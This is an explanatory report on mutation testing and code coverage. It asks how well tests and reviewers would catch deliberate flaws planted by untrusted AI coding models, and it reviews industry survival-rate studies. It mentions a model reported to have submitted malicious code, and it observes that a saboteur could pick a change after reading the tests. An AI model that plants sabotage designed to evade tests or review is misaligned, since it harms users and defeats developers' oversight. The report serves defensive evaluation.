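# Whether Tests and Reviewers Can Catch Subtle Sabotage in AI-Written Code

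## What mutation testing measures and why it bears on sabotage

Mutation testing measures how good a program's tests are. A researcher makes a small deliberate change to working code, runs the tests and checks whether any of them fail. Software engineers have used the technique since the 1970s to find gaps in their tests. AI systems now write most of the code at some of the leading AI laboratories, and mutation testing also bears on whether tests and human reviewers would catch a small harmful flaw that one of those systems planted on purpose.

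According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that reached production. Anthropic's leadership has put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai in Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Human developers then review that code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

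Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck because its engineers now merge far more code than they used to. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied data from 718 firms and found that after firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. These figures do not show whether more flaws get through, since longer reviews with more comments could just as well mean that reviewers are catching more.

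Sabotage means a harmful flaw that a person or an AI system puts into code on purpose. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a model under test had submitted malicious code to a real software project. Most coding models have presumably never done this, but a developer who cannot establish that a model has good intent has to treat it as an untrusted coding model and ask how well the ordinary checks on code would work if the model were attempting sabotage.

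### The ordinary checks

A test suite is a collection of small programs, each of which runs part of the software on a chosen input and checks the result. Whatever decides whether the result is right is called the test oracle. Usually it is an expected value that a developer has written into the test, such as 12 for a particular input. In their 2011 review, *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, Jia and Harman note that checking outputs is often the most expensive part of testing, because somebody has to know the right answer.

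A test-adequacy metric is a number used to judge whether a test suite is good enough. The most familiar is code coverage, the share of the code that runs when the tests run, whether or not any test checks what that code produced. Besides testing, teams check code through review. A reviewer other than the author reads each change before it joins the shared codebase and approves it, requests changes or rejects it. The reviewer used to be a colleague but may now be another AI system.

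### How mutation testing works

Suppose an online shop charges a delivery fee on orders below 50 and delivers orders of 50 or more for free. The program compares the order total with 50 to set the fee. It passes both of its tests, one of which checks that an order of 20 is charged the fee and the other that an order of 80 is delivered free.

The tests have to pass on the original program before mutation testing can start. If one fails, the developer must first repair the program, because otherwise a failure on an altered copy would not show that the tests had caught the change. A tool then copies the program and changes one thing in the copy. In this example, it replaces "50 or more" with "more than 50". The altered copy is a mutant, and the rule that produced it (replace "at least" with "more than") is a mutation operator. Other operators swap a plus for a minus, or an "and" for an "or".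 Mothra, an early system for the programming language Fortran, had 22 operators.

Next the tool runs the same tests on the mutant. The suite kills the mutant if at least one test fails; otherwise the mutant survives.

| Order total | Original program | Mutant | Would a test at this total kill the mutant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | fee | fee | no |
| 50 | free delivery | fee | yes |
| 80 | free delivery | free delivery | no |

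The shop's two tests give the same results on both versions, so the mutant survives, even though the tests cover both outcomes of the comparison. The two programs behave differently only for an order of exactly 50. A developer who sees that the mutant survived can kill it by adding a test for that order.

To detect the mutant, the new test has to run the altered line with an input that makes it behave differently from the original, the difference has to reach the program's output, and the test has to check that output. A test that placed an order of 50 and checked only that the program did not crash would leave the mutant alive.

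The tool repeats this for every place in the program where one of its operators applies, making one change per copy, and counts the mutants that survive. The survival rate is their share of all the mutants. Even a modest program yields many mutants, and each needs its own run of the tests, so the computing time required has limited the technique's use from the start. One remedy is to test only a random sample of the mutants. In experiments that Jia and Harman summarise, a 10% sample was only 16% less effective than the full set, as measured by mutation score.

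Some mutants survive because no test can kill them. For example, a program might return the larger of two numbers by checking whether the first is greater than the second. Changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" doesn't affect the result, because the two conditions differ only when the numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the program returns. A mutant that always behaves exactly like the original is called an equivalent mutant. This edit is of the same kind as the one that took free delivery away from the shop's customers, so it is hard to tell from the look of an edit whether it matters. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, because the general problem of deciding whether two programs behave identically is undecidable. People therefore have to examine doubtful cases by hand, and *Learning from Mutants* (2026), a paper that applies mutation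 to the training of small language models, still lists equivalent mutants as a long-standing obstacle.

The mutation score leaves them out where it can:

mutation score = mutants killed ÷ (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If a tool makes 100 mutants, of which 5 are equivalent, and the tests kill 76, the score is 76 ÷ 95, or 80%. The survival rate is 24%, but better tests could have caught only 19 of the 24 survivors. Someone who has not identified the 5 equivalent mutants would report a score of 76%, which slightly understates how good the tests are.

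Mutation testing traditionally produces a score. Petrovic (2021) instead showed engineers at Google individual surviving mutants during code review, reasoning that people are most likely to act on a finding while they are already looking at the code. Calculating all mutants for Google's code would also have required too much computation.

### The 1978 paper and its two assumptions

Richard Lipton came up with mutation testing as a student and described it in a 1971 term paper. *A Mutation Carol* (Lipton, 2022) quotes a story in which his professor, Dave Parnas, thought it was either a bad idea or a reasonably clever one that did not merit a PhD. The paper usually cited as the founding reference is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which offered practising programmers advice on choosing test inputs.

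A mutation testing tool can create only a tiny fraction of the faults that a program might contain, so the method's inventors justified it with two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code that a few small edits would fix. The coupling effect is that tests which catch simple faults will also catch most complex ones. Both assumptions could be false, and researchers have since tested them against real faults.

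*Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, 1980) explains how the first assumption is used. A tester would like to conclude that a program is correct if it gives the right answer on every test input, but no general procedure can establish this except for trivial kinds of program. Budd and colleagues settled for the weaker conclusion that a program that passes every test is either correct or "pathological". A program is not pathological if it was written by a competent programmer who understands the task well. They assumed that such a program is either correct or close to a correct program.

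The rest is a process of elimination. Consider all the programs close to *P*, and suppose that the test inputs meet two conditions:

1. *P* gives the right answer on every input in *D*.
2. Every program close to *P* either behaves exactly like *P* or gives a different answer from *P* on at least one input in *D*.

By assumption, one of these programs, call it *Q*, is correct. If *Q* differed from *P* on some test input, *P* would be wrong on that input, which the first condition rules out. So *Q* behaves exactly like *P*, and *P* is also correct.

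Suppose the developer in the delivery example had written "more than 50" by mistake. One mutant of this faulty program uses "50 or more", which is the correct rule. To kill that mutant, the developer needs a test at exactly 50, and writing it requires deciding what the fee should be at that amount. Mutation testing can thus reveal a fault that was already in the program, but only with a sound oracle, which here means that the developer knows the shop's policy.

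The set of nearby programs is still far too large to go through. The coupling effect allows the tester to check only the programs a single change away and to trust that the same test inputs will deal with the rest. The researcher Jeff Offutt later stated the claim more carefully: tests that detect all the simple faults in a program will detect a high percentage of the complex faults. A simple fault is one that a single change to the code can represent. Researchers also call an individual real fault coupled to a mutant if the tests that expose the fault also kill the mutant.

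The elimination argument requires a correct program close to the one being tested, whatever the programmer's intent. If a saboteur altered one comparison in otherwise correct code, the correct program would be one mutation away, and the argument would hold just as it does for an accidental error. But sabotage removes the reason for believing that a correct program is close by. Budd and colleagues based that belief on the programmer's competence and understanding of the task, and a capable saboteur may have both. Their definition also assumes that the programmer was trying to write a correct program, which hardly needed stating in 1980.

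They also did not have to consider non-human programmers. In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) pointed out that in machine learning not all "programmers" are human, and that their competence may not always show in the code. They were discussing training algorithms that produce models, not models that write source code, but the same difficulty applies. A hypothesis about how competent people go wrong is not direct evidence of how a language model goes wrong, let alone of what it would write if it meant to do harm.

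### Mutants, mistakes and sabotage

A reviewer who finds "more than 50" in the shop's delivery code can't tell from the line alone whether a mutation tool generated it, a developer misremembered the policy, or someone put it there to overcharge customers.

However, these flaws arise in very different circumstances, which may leave no trace in the code. A mutation tool applies its rules mechanically wherever they fit, in copies that nobody intends to ship, and records every change. A developer who makes a mistake does not know it is there and would be glad to have a colleague find it. A saboteur chooses where to put the flaw and would prefer that nobody looked.

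DeMillo and colleagues devised mutation testing to measure tests, so a mutation score describes the test suite and not the programmer's intentions. The code may be malicious even when the score is high, and a surviving mutant is no sign that anyone has done anything wrong.

Mutation testing is still relevant to sabotage because a programmer's intentions don't affect a test's result. A test at exactly 50 fails on the faulty rule regardless of who wrote the rule or why. The survival rate therefore gives some idea of how often a test suite would miss small changes in behaviour, whether accidental or deliberate. Researchers can examine code review similarly, by putting a known flaw into a change (a seeded flaw) and recording whether the reviewer finds it. Unlike tests, reviewers can become suspicious of an author and read more closely, which could matter for detecting sabotage.

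A test suite that misses a large share of mechanical changes would very probably miss some deliberate ones too. But a suite that kills 95% of mutants does not mean a saboteur would have a 5% chance of success, because the 95% is an average over changes that a tool made throughout the program without regard to the tests. A saboteur needs only one change to survive, and may have read the tests before choosing it.

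## How often small changes survive a test suite

Published survival rates range from about 9% to about 70% for ordinary test suites, and are higher for some automated tools. Much of the spread comes from what researchers counted, especially whether they put mutants in code that no test runs.

### Google's 17 million mutants

The largest data set comes from Google, whose engineers see surviving mutants as comments during code review. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) covers all 16,935,148 mutants that Google's system had made since its general release, from 776,740 code changes in ten programming languages. Of these, 12.5% survived the existing tests. Survival rates ranged from 9.6% to 16.3% across the system's five mutation operators, and from 9.4% to 16.3% across languages, excluding three with too little data to analyse.

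When a developer sends a change for review, the system identifies which changed lines the tests run. It tries to make one mutant on each of those lines, skipping code that Google's engineers consider not worth mutating, and then runs the tests that reach the line. The 12.5% rate therefore covers only a narrow selection of the possible changes.

Google's system creates mutants only in lines that tests run, because mutants in other lines would always survive and developers already get a separate report of those lines. Counting mutants in untested lines would raise the survival rate. Suppose tests run 80% of the changed lines and 12.5% of the mutants in those lines survive. All the mutants in the other 20% would survive, so the overall rate would be 30% if mutants were spread evenly across the lines.

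Petrović and colleagues use the word "arid" for code that is not worth mutating, such as logging statements. They built up the rules for recognising it from developers' complaints. At first, developers considered 15% of the mutants they saw productive, meaning that the mutant was not equivalent to the original and a test to kill it would have improved the test suite. With more than a hundred rules in place, that share rose to 89%. Developers rarely test arid code, so mutants in it tend to survive, and leaving them out lowers the survival rate. But the developers were deciding whether a test was worth writing, presumably with accidental faults in mind, so their feedback doesn't show whether a deliberate change to the same code could do harm.

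Together these restrictions remove nearly all the possible mutants. In a random sample of 5,000 code changes, the median change had 820 possible mutants. Allowing only one per line reduced the median to 77, and leaving out arid code reduced it to 7. For this reason, Petrović and colleagues warn that 87.5% is not a mutation score in the traditional sense.

The figure also describes the tests as they were when review began. A follow-up, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), counted the surviving mutants that developers saw at the start of a review and again when the change was ready to merge. The median fell from one to zero because developers added tests during review. Mutants also survived less often in files whose developers had previously seen more of them (a rank correlation of −0.50). Teams at Google choose whether to use the system,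 so the 12.5% comes from teams that wanted mutation testing and were getting practice at it. Teams that have never tried it may well do worse.

### Why mutants on the same line share a fate

One mutant per line is usually enough to represent the others on that line. For the follow-up, Petrović and colleagues modified the system to make every mutant it could on the lines developers had changed to fix 1,502 important bugs. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none.

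A likely reason is that detection depends more on where a change is than on what it is. If a test checks a price that the program calculates, most errors in the price will make the test fail, but if no test checks it, the test suite will miss even a large error.

The delivery-fee program is an exception. Its tests used orders of 20 and 80. A mutant that made delivery free for every order would fail the test at 20, and one that charged every order would fail the test at 80. The mutant that also charged the fee on orders of exactly 50 survived, because neither test used that value. This often happens with comparisons, because some mutants change the result for a single input and others for half of all inputs.

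One mutant is thus usually a fair sample of its line, so the limit of one per line probably distorts Google's survival rate less than the other two restrictions do. Survivors therefore also cluster on the same lines. A 12.5% survival rate is closer to meaning that the tests barely check about one in eight of the mutated lines and check the rest fairly well than that every small change has the same one-in-eight chance of getting past them.

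### Facebook's higher figure

For *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) made 15,493 mutants, or small deliberate changes, over two months in the code of Facebook's (now Meta's) Android apps. For nearly all of the 17 types of change used often enough to analyse, about 60% to 70% of the mutants survived the company's unit, integration and system tests. Weighting each type by how often it occurred gives an overall survival rate of about 63%.

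Beller and colleagues wanted mutants that resembled real mistakes, so they derived nearly all their mutation operators from past bugs. They drew on a public collection of bugs from six open-source Java projects, more than 18,000 fixes for crashes in Facebook's mobile apps, and small edits that had made a failing test pass or a passing test fail. They extracted common patterns with a Facebook tool that learns to repair bugs from earlier repairs, then applied the patterns in reverse to create bugs. Each day they took a random 100 of the previous day's code changes, tried to alter a changed line in each, and submitted the results for testing like any other change. Facebook doesn't run every test on every change, but the tests it selects have at least a 99% chance of including one that would catch a given regression, so skipped tests explain little of the survival rate.

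Mutants survived about five times as often at Facebook as at Google. Beller and colleagues suggest that mutants based on real bugs are harder to catch than traditional ones, though they describe their results as evidence, not proof. This is probably not the main explanation, because the gap is about as large when both companies' mutants make much the same edit. Deleting a statement or a block of statements accounts for 68% of Google's mutants, and 12.7% of those survived. Several of Facebook's patterns also delete a statement or a block, and between 60% and 67% of the resulting mutants survived. Facebook's learned patterns also specify the kind of code around the edit, which could affect survival, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the gap.

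The code bases also differ. Facebook's was a mobile app whose developers relied heavily on user interface tests, including screenshot comparisons, and only 2,060 distinct tests ran any mutated code. Beller and colleagues assume that the app was tested as thoroughly as is feasible in practice. They also caution against comparing survival rates between programs, since a weak test suite makes any set of mutants look hard to catch.

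Google also left out lines that no test runs, whereas Beller and colleagues describe no such step and mutated changed lines whether or not any test reached them. They inserted a logging statement into each mutant to record which tests ran it, and the log suggests that many of the survivors were in untested code. It records 15,522 visits by tests, 11,910 to mutants that the tests killed and 3,612 to survivors. The published kill rates imply about 9,750 survivors. If each visit stands for one test reaching one mutant, tests reached at most 3,612 of the survivors and never ran the other 6,000 or more.

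On the same reading, at most 39% of the mutants that tests reached survived, and fewer if several tests reached the same survivor. Beller and colleagues do not publish a survival rate for tested code, and this estimate depends on their log being complete. If it is roughly right, untested code explains more of the gap between the two companies than realism does, although some difference would remain.

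Beller and colleagues also showed each of 26 developers a surviving mutant of code that developer had recently written. Twenty-two agreed that it exposed a lack of testing, and almost half of the 26 intended to add a test or had already done so. Others said that the code was about to be retired or that the altered value only went into a log. In several cases the developer had since written a test that would have killed the mutant, so, as at Google, some mutants survived because the researchers checked before the tests were written.

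A third company's results fall between the two. In *Extreme mutation testing in practice*, Betka and Wagner (2021) ran a widely used mutation tool on a Java project from the semiconductor industry with more than 11,000 unit tests. With the tool's seven default operators, 27% of mutants survived (2,176 of 7,989), and with all 66 operators, 30% did (23,835 of 79,350). The tests ran 89% of the lines in the methods they called, so some of the survivors were probably in lines that no test ran. If the mutants were spread evenly across those methods, about 18% of the default mutants on tested lines survived, not far from Google's rate.

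### Removing a whole method

A method is a named block of code that does one job, such as adding an item to an order. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, deleted everything inside a method and checked whether any test failed. If the method was supposed to return a number, they made one version that returned 0 and another that returned 1. They called a method pseudo-tested if all the tests passed on every altered version.

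They illustrate this with a small calculator that starts at 0. Its only test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. The test runs every line of the calculator, but it still passes if the contents of the "add" method are deleted, because the total stays at 0, which is also even.

Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 open-source Java projects and counted only methods that the tests ran. In six projects with unit tests, an average of 11.41% of methods were pseudo-tested. In eight projects where they used system tests, the average was 35.48%. System tests run a large part of a program at once and compare the end result, so a lot of code can run without affecting anything the test checks. But no project contributed both kinds of test, so differences between the projects may account for some of the gap. Individual projects ranged from 1.9% to 71.4%, and the highest figure is based on only 49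 methods. The researchers left out constructors, very simple methods and, in the main analysis, methods that return complex objects.

In the semiconductor project, Betka and Wagner found that 291 of 2,041 methods, or 14%, were pseudo-tested. They also cite a median of 10.1% for 19 open-source projects. They examined 25 of the 291, chosen for variety. Eight had tests that checked no results. One such test opened and closed network connections without checking that they worked. Three had tests that checked only some results. The other 14 methods ran only incidentally while a test was checking something else, and many of these did minor jobs such as logging.

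The size of a change seems to matter surprisingly little. In the same project, deleting a whole method went undetected about half as often as making a small edit, a smaller difference than one would expect. A test suite that passes without a method will also miss most smaller changes inside it, except those that crash the program, which can make a test fail even if it checks no results.

### What fuzzers find

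A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes. Nobody has to work out the right answer for each input, so a fuzzer can try far more inputs than a person could write tests for. Fuzzers, which security engineers use to find vulnerabilities, might seem a natural way to catch what ordinary tests miss.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) tested four popular fuzzers on 141,278 mutants of C and C++ software, including the data transfer tool curl. Some of the mutation operators imitated known types of security weakness. Each fuzzer first explored the unaltered program for 48 hours, which the researchers repeated 13 times, and then ran for another hour on each group of mutants.

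The best of the four fuzzers, AFL++, reached the altered code in 30.9% of the mutants and detected 28.3% of those it reached. That comes to 8.8% of all the mutants, so 91% survived. Adding a tool that checks for memory errors raised the share detected to 9.1%. Görz and colleagues also gave the fuzzers more time, 24 hours, on a sample of 690 surviving mutants, but the fuzzers detected only three of them.

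Fuzzers missed most mutants because they never ran the altered code. When they did run it, their main weakness was relying on crashes to detect faults, since many faults produce a wrong answer without a crash. Görz and colleagues examined 100 undetected mutants by hand and judged that 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways that a check for crashes was unlikely to catch. Another 5 might have led to crashes, and 11 behaved the same as the original program.

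Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, saw the same effect on a much smaller scale. They made random changes to a short program that sorts numbers. Roughly a quarter of the changed versions passed a set of ten tests that compared the output with the right answer, while 84.8% compiled and finished without crashing.

### Survivors that are not missed flaws

A survival rate overstates how many flaws the tests miss, because some surviving changes are harmless. The clearest cases are equivalent mutants, which don't change the program's results. Petrović and colleagues give the example of code that stores the result of a slow calculation for reuse. If a change removes this code, the program repeats the calculation and gives the same answer more slowly.

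Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. Görz and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 10% to 23% of all mutants, and *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 4% to 39%. Equivalent mutants make up a larger share of the survivors than of all mutants, because tests can't kill them. If 10% of the default mutants in the semiconductor project were equivalent, they would make up more than a third of the survivors. The tests would then have missed 17 of every 90 killable mutants, or 19%, rather than the raw 27%.

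With enough tests, most of the mutants that survive are equivalent. *An Empirical Evaluation of Manually Created Equivalent Mutants* (Straubinger, Degenhart and Fraser, 2024) used data from a game in which some university students altered Java code and others wrote tests to catch the changes. Over five years the students produced 18,223 valid mutants of ten Java classes, and 11,261 tests. The pooled tests killed all but 8.93% of the mutants. The paper estimates, partly from a sample checked by hand, that 5.75% of all the mutants were equivalent. By that estimate, no test could have killed nearly two thirds of the survivors. Few real programs have this many tests for their size, or tests written by people competing to kill mutants.

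A mutant can also behave differently from the original and still be correct. For example, a specification might require a sorting program to print the numbers in order but allow any number of spaces between them. A mutant that changes only the spacing is not equivalent to the original, but it still meets the specification.

Schulte and colleagues call a mutant neutral if it passes all the tests, whether or not it is equivalent to the original program. They copied, deleted and swapped random pieces of code in 22 programs, changing only code that the tests ran. On average 36.8% of the mutants were neutral, and no program had fewer than 21.2%. Poor tests don't fully explain this, since the average was still 26.7% for four sorting programs whose tests ran every line. The researchers examined 35 neutral mutants of one sorting program by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. At most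 six were equivalent to the original. The other 29 differed in ways the specification permitted, such as spacing or redundant steps, so a test that failed any of them would reject a correct program.

In that program, every survivor in the sample was harmless, whereas Görz and colleagues found that 84 of their 100 survivors changed behaviour. The two results are compatible because a change in behaviour is not always a fault. A 34-line sorting program is also among the easiest programs to specify and test, so its survivors are a poor guide to those of a large system. Whether a survivor is harmless also depends on the specification. For example, a mutant that gives the right answer slowly is faulty only if the specification sets a time limit.

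### Telling them apart

Because no algorithm can settle equivalence in every case, somebody has to examine the surviving mutants, and people often misjudge them. In the students' game, a player whose mutant had survived could be challenged to either write a test that killed it or concede that it was equivalent. Players conceded 1,000 times, and in 658 of those cases the mutant was not equivalent. Straubinger and colleagues acknowledge that some players may have conceded just to get on with the game. In some games, players also had to state whether they meant a mutant to be equivalent when they submitted it. They labelled 88% of their mutants correctly overall, but only 54% to 64% of the equivalent ones.

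Experienced programmers did better in an older experiment that Straubinger and colleagues describe. They judged 80% of the mutants of four Cobol programs correctly, but mistook 12% of the killable mutants for equivalent ones. This mistake is more serious than the reverse, because the team then stops counting a real gap in its tests and its mutation score rises. Judging equivalence is also slow. Another study that Straubinger and colleagues cite put the time at 15 minutes per mutant. At that rate, one person would need about 14 working weeks to judge the 2,176 default survivors in the semiconductor project.

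Language models can do some of the work of identifying equivalent mutants. Shu and colleagues tested 13 models on 3,302 pairs of original and mutated Java code and 1,088 pairs in C. They scored each method by its F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the mutants it labels equivalent really are) with recall (how many of the equivalent mutants it finds). They calculated the score separately for equivalent and non-equivalent mutants and averaged the two. When they trained only a small classifier that read the models' output, the best scores were 81.88% for Java and 75.15% for C. A traditional method, which compiles both versions and checks whether the compiled code is identical, scored at most 50.80% and 10.08%. Models trained further on the task scored highest, and models that only received instructions in a prompt did worse.

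The gap over the traditional method comes partly from the scoring. Shu and colleagues counted every pair that failed to compile as a wrong answer for the compiler. Their C data is also unusual because 83% of the mutants are equivalent. A method that labeled every mutant equivalent would score about 45% on that data, far above the compiler's 10%. The training and test examples came from the same programs, so the models may score lower on programs they weren't trained on.

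The models were old by the time the results appeared in 2026. They included GPT-3.5, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder. The strongest models of late 2026 may be much better at this, but the experiment didn't include them.

### Which rates hold for which changes

The main survival rates for small changes compare as follows.

| Changes | What they had to survive | Survival rate | Source |
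|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made, in ten Java classes | 11,261 tests, pooled from a game about killing mutants | 8.9% | Straubinger and colleagues |
| One per changed line, only in lines that tests run, without arid code | Google's tests at the start of review | 12.5% | Petrović and colleagues |
| Standard mutants in one semiconductor project | Unit tests | 27% to 30% | Betka and Wagner |
| Random copying, deleting and swapping in code that tests run | The tests of 22 programs | 36.8% | Schulte and colleagues |
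| Mostly based on past bugs, in changed lines with or without tests | Facebook's unit, integration and system tests | about 60% to 70% | Beller and colleagues |
| Standard and security-related mutants in C and C++ | The best of four fuzzers | 91% | Görz and colleagues |

For small mechanical changes to code that the tests run, a survival rate of roughly 10% to 40% is a defensible estimate. Google's rate is near the bottom of this range, and the rate for the 22 programs is near the top, as is Facebook's if the 39% derived from its log is right. A team that tests carefully and acts on surviving mutants can expect a rate towards the lower end. For changes anywhere in a program, the rate depends heavily on how much of the code the tests run, and it can exceed 60%.

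These survival rates count all changes, including equivalent mutants and others that do no harm. Excluding those would lower the rates, perhaps by a lot in programs with good tests, but none of these studies measured by how much in a large system. People wrote the tests in every study except the one on fuzzers, so the rates may not apply to test suites written by coding models.

The range also assumes that nobody is trying to get the changes past the tests. A modest amount of information can shift the survival rate. When Google's system chose mutation operators based on how earlier mutants in similar code had fared, instead of at random, the rate rose by more than 40%. A 40% relative increase would take a rate of 12.5% to about 17.5%. The system was meant to find mutants that developers would find useful, and it used only past results.

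## Where code coverage and mutation scores mislead

Development teams usually judge their tests by a single percentage. Most use code coverage, which a tool can compute in one run of the tests, and some use a mutation score. A high figure for either is weaker evidence that the tests would catch a new fault than people tend to assume, so 90% coverage is not enough reason to trust an untrusted model's code once it passes.

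### What coverage counts

Some forms of coverage are stricter than others. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and decision coverage is the share of its branches that they take. For decisions that combine several conditions, modified condition coverage reaches 100% only when the tests try every combination of true and false, which takes 2ⁿ tests for *n* conditions.

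Suppose the online shop delivers for free if the order is 50 or more and the address is in the same country. Four tests combine orders of 20 and 80 with a domestic and a foreign address, and they reach 100% on all three measures. But no test uses an order of exactly 50, so the mutant with "more than 50" would survive. Coverage would also stay at 100% if a developer deleted every check from the tests.

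Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, using 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five open-source Java programs, including a charting library and a compiler. For each fault, they compared two versions of the developers' test suite. The first passed on the faulty program. The second differed by a single test, which the developers had added or strengthened and which failed because of the fault. Some fixes came with several such tests, so there were 480 pairs of suites.

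In 258 of the 480 pairs, or 54%, the test that exposed the fault added no statement coverage in the classes (units of Java code) that the fix changed. The earlier tests had already run every statement there that the new test ran, so a coverage report would have marked those statements as tested even though the earlier tests missed the fault.

The study included only faults that the first suite in each pair had missed, so the 54% figure does not apply to faults that the developers' tests caught straight away. The suites also covered most of the code already, which left the new tests little room to add coverage. In a program with poor coverage, more of the fault-exposing tests would probably run new code. But faults like these are the ones that get past a well-covered test suite, and for more than half of them, coverage did not indicate that a test was missing.

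Tests that meet strict coverage rules can still have gaps. Aviation has some of the strictest rules. DO-178B, a standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, requires a form of coverage closely related to modified condition coverage for the most critical software on an aircraft. *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Testing for Improving the Test Quality* (Baker and Habli, 2013) applied mutation testing to airborne software that had already met the coverage requirements for certification and passed peer review. Some mutants survived, exposing gaps in the tests that both checks had missed. Few programs get as much testing and inspection as airborne software, so ordinary software with similar coverage is unlikely to have fewer gaps.

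*Which Software Faults Are Tests Not Detecting?* (Petrić, Hall and Bowes, 2020) covers more ordinary programs, ten popular open-source Java systems. Combined statement and branch coverage was between 67% and 87% in eight of them and below 50% in the other two. In six of the ten, the tests killed fewer than half of the mutants, so at least four systems with coverage of at least 67% had tests that missed most mutants. Petrić and colleagues ran each group of tests separately, which may have lowered the kill rates somewhat if they counted a mutant as surviving when one group missed it but another killed it.

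### The dispute over test suite size

These cases show that weak tests can have high coverage. Coverage could still be a useful guide if suites with higher coverage generally caught more faults, but researchers have argued for years about whether they do.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, built 31,000 test suites by drawing tests at random from the developers' own suites for five large Java programs. For each program, they made 1,000 suites of each size, starting with 3, 10 and 30 tests and going up to 3,000 where the program had enough. They used mutants as stand-ins for faults and scored each suite in two ways. The first score was the share of all mutants that the suite killed, which rises as a suite runs more code. The second was the share it killed of the mutants in code it ran, which shows how thoroughly the suite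 checks that code.

They then calculated a rank correlation between coverage and each score, which is 1 if both put the suites in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With suites of all sizes pooled, the correlation between statement coverage and the share of all mutants killed was between 0.81 and 0.95. But a suite of 1,000 tests will run more code and kill more mutants than a suite of ten, so size alone could produce a high correlation.

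When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and the share of mutants killed always fell. It was generally moderate (0.4 to 0.7) when they counted all mutants, and low (under 0.4) when they counted only mutants in code that the suite ran. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation dropped from at least 0.80 to almost nothing, while for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office documents, coverage remained informative, with correlations of 0.46 to 0.85 when all mutants were counted. In a database program, suites with higher coverage killed a smaller share of the mutants they reached, even before any adjustment for size, because some of its tests ran a lot of code and checked little of it.

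The three forms of coverage ranked the test suites in nearly the same order, so the stricter forms added little information about how many mutants a suite would kill.

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion at the same conference. They measured the existing test suites of about 250 open-source Java projects. Statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed and predicted it better than branch or path coverage did. Suite size did not improve the prediction. They pointed out that developers seldom choose between several suites for one program and usually want to know how good their only suite is.

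The two studies disagree largely because they made different comparisons. A mutant in code that no test runs always survives, so a suite that runs 30% of a program can kill at most about 30% of its mutants. Coverage presumably varies widely across hundreds of projects, and this ceiling alone would produce a strong correlation. Coverage varies much less among random suites of equal size for a single program, so the quality of the checks matters more.

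Six years later, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020) criticised the practice of holding size constant. Its eight authors included Gopinath and Holmes, from the two sides of the dispute. They argued that a developer writes tests to exercise a feature or cover a branch, and the number of tests follows from that. If aiming for higher coverage leads a developer to write more tests, and the extra tests catch more faults, then comparing only suites of equal size leaves out part of coverage's benefit.

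Coverage and test suite size rise together so closely that holding size constant leaves little variation in coverage. If they always moved in step, all suites of a given size would have the same coverage, so coverage couldn't correlate with anything. A lower correlation after holding size constant therefore can't establish that size was the real cause.

Chen and colleagues are right that the drop does not make coverage useless. But Inozemtseva and Holmes's result still holds as a description. When two suites have the same number of tests, the one with higher coverage is often no better at checking the code it runs. How well the tests check that code determines whether they catch a flaw in it.

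### What a mutation score counts

A mutation score avoids the most obvious weakness of coverage, because a test must fail on the altered code, not just run it, to kill a mutant. But the score is meant to exclude equivalent mutants, so it depends on an estimate of how many there are, and that estimate can change the score enormously. Inozemtseva and Holmes counted every mutant that a program's full test suite failed to kill as equivalent, a common shortcut when thousands survive. For Apache POI, the full suite killed 17,935 of 27,565 mutants, or 65%. The shortcut removes the other 9,630 from the calculation and raises the score to 100%. This did little harm in their experiment, which compared parts of a suite with the whole. But the score would be meaningless as a measure of the whole suite, because every suite would score 100%.

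Even if the count of equivalent mutants is right, the score depends heavily on which other mutants the tool makes. Suppose it makes 100 mutants of the online shop's program, none of them equivalent. Eighty change how the program calculates the order total, and any test that checks a total kills them all. The other 20 change ten separate rules, such as the delivery threshold or the expiry date of a discount, with two mutants for each rule. The shop's tests check totals and five of the ten rules.

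| Part of the program | Mutants | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Order total | 80 | 80 |
| Five rules with tests | 10 | 10 |
| Five rules without tests | 10 | 0 |
| Whole program | 100 | 90 |

The score is 90%, although the tests leave half of the shop's rules unchecked. Eighty of the mutants are redundant, because any test that checks a total catches all of them. If each group of mutants that are caught or missed together counted once, the tests would score 6 out of 11, or 55%. If the tool made another 100 mutants of the order total, the ordinary score would rise to 95% without any change to the tests. Redundant mutants can also lower a score if they cluster in code that the tests check poorly, but easy ones nearly always raise it.

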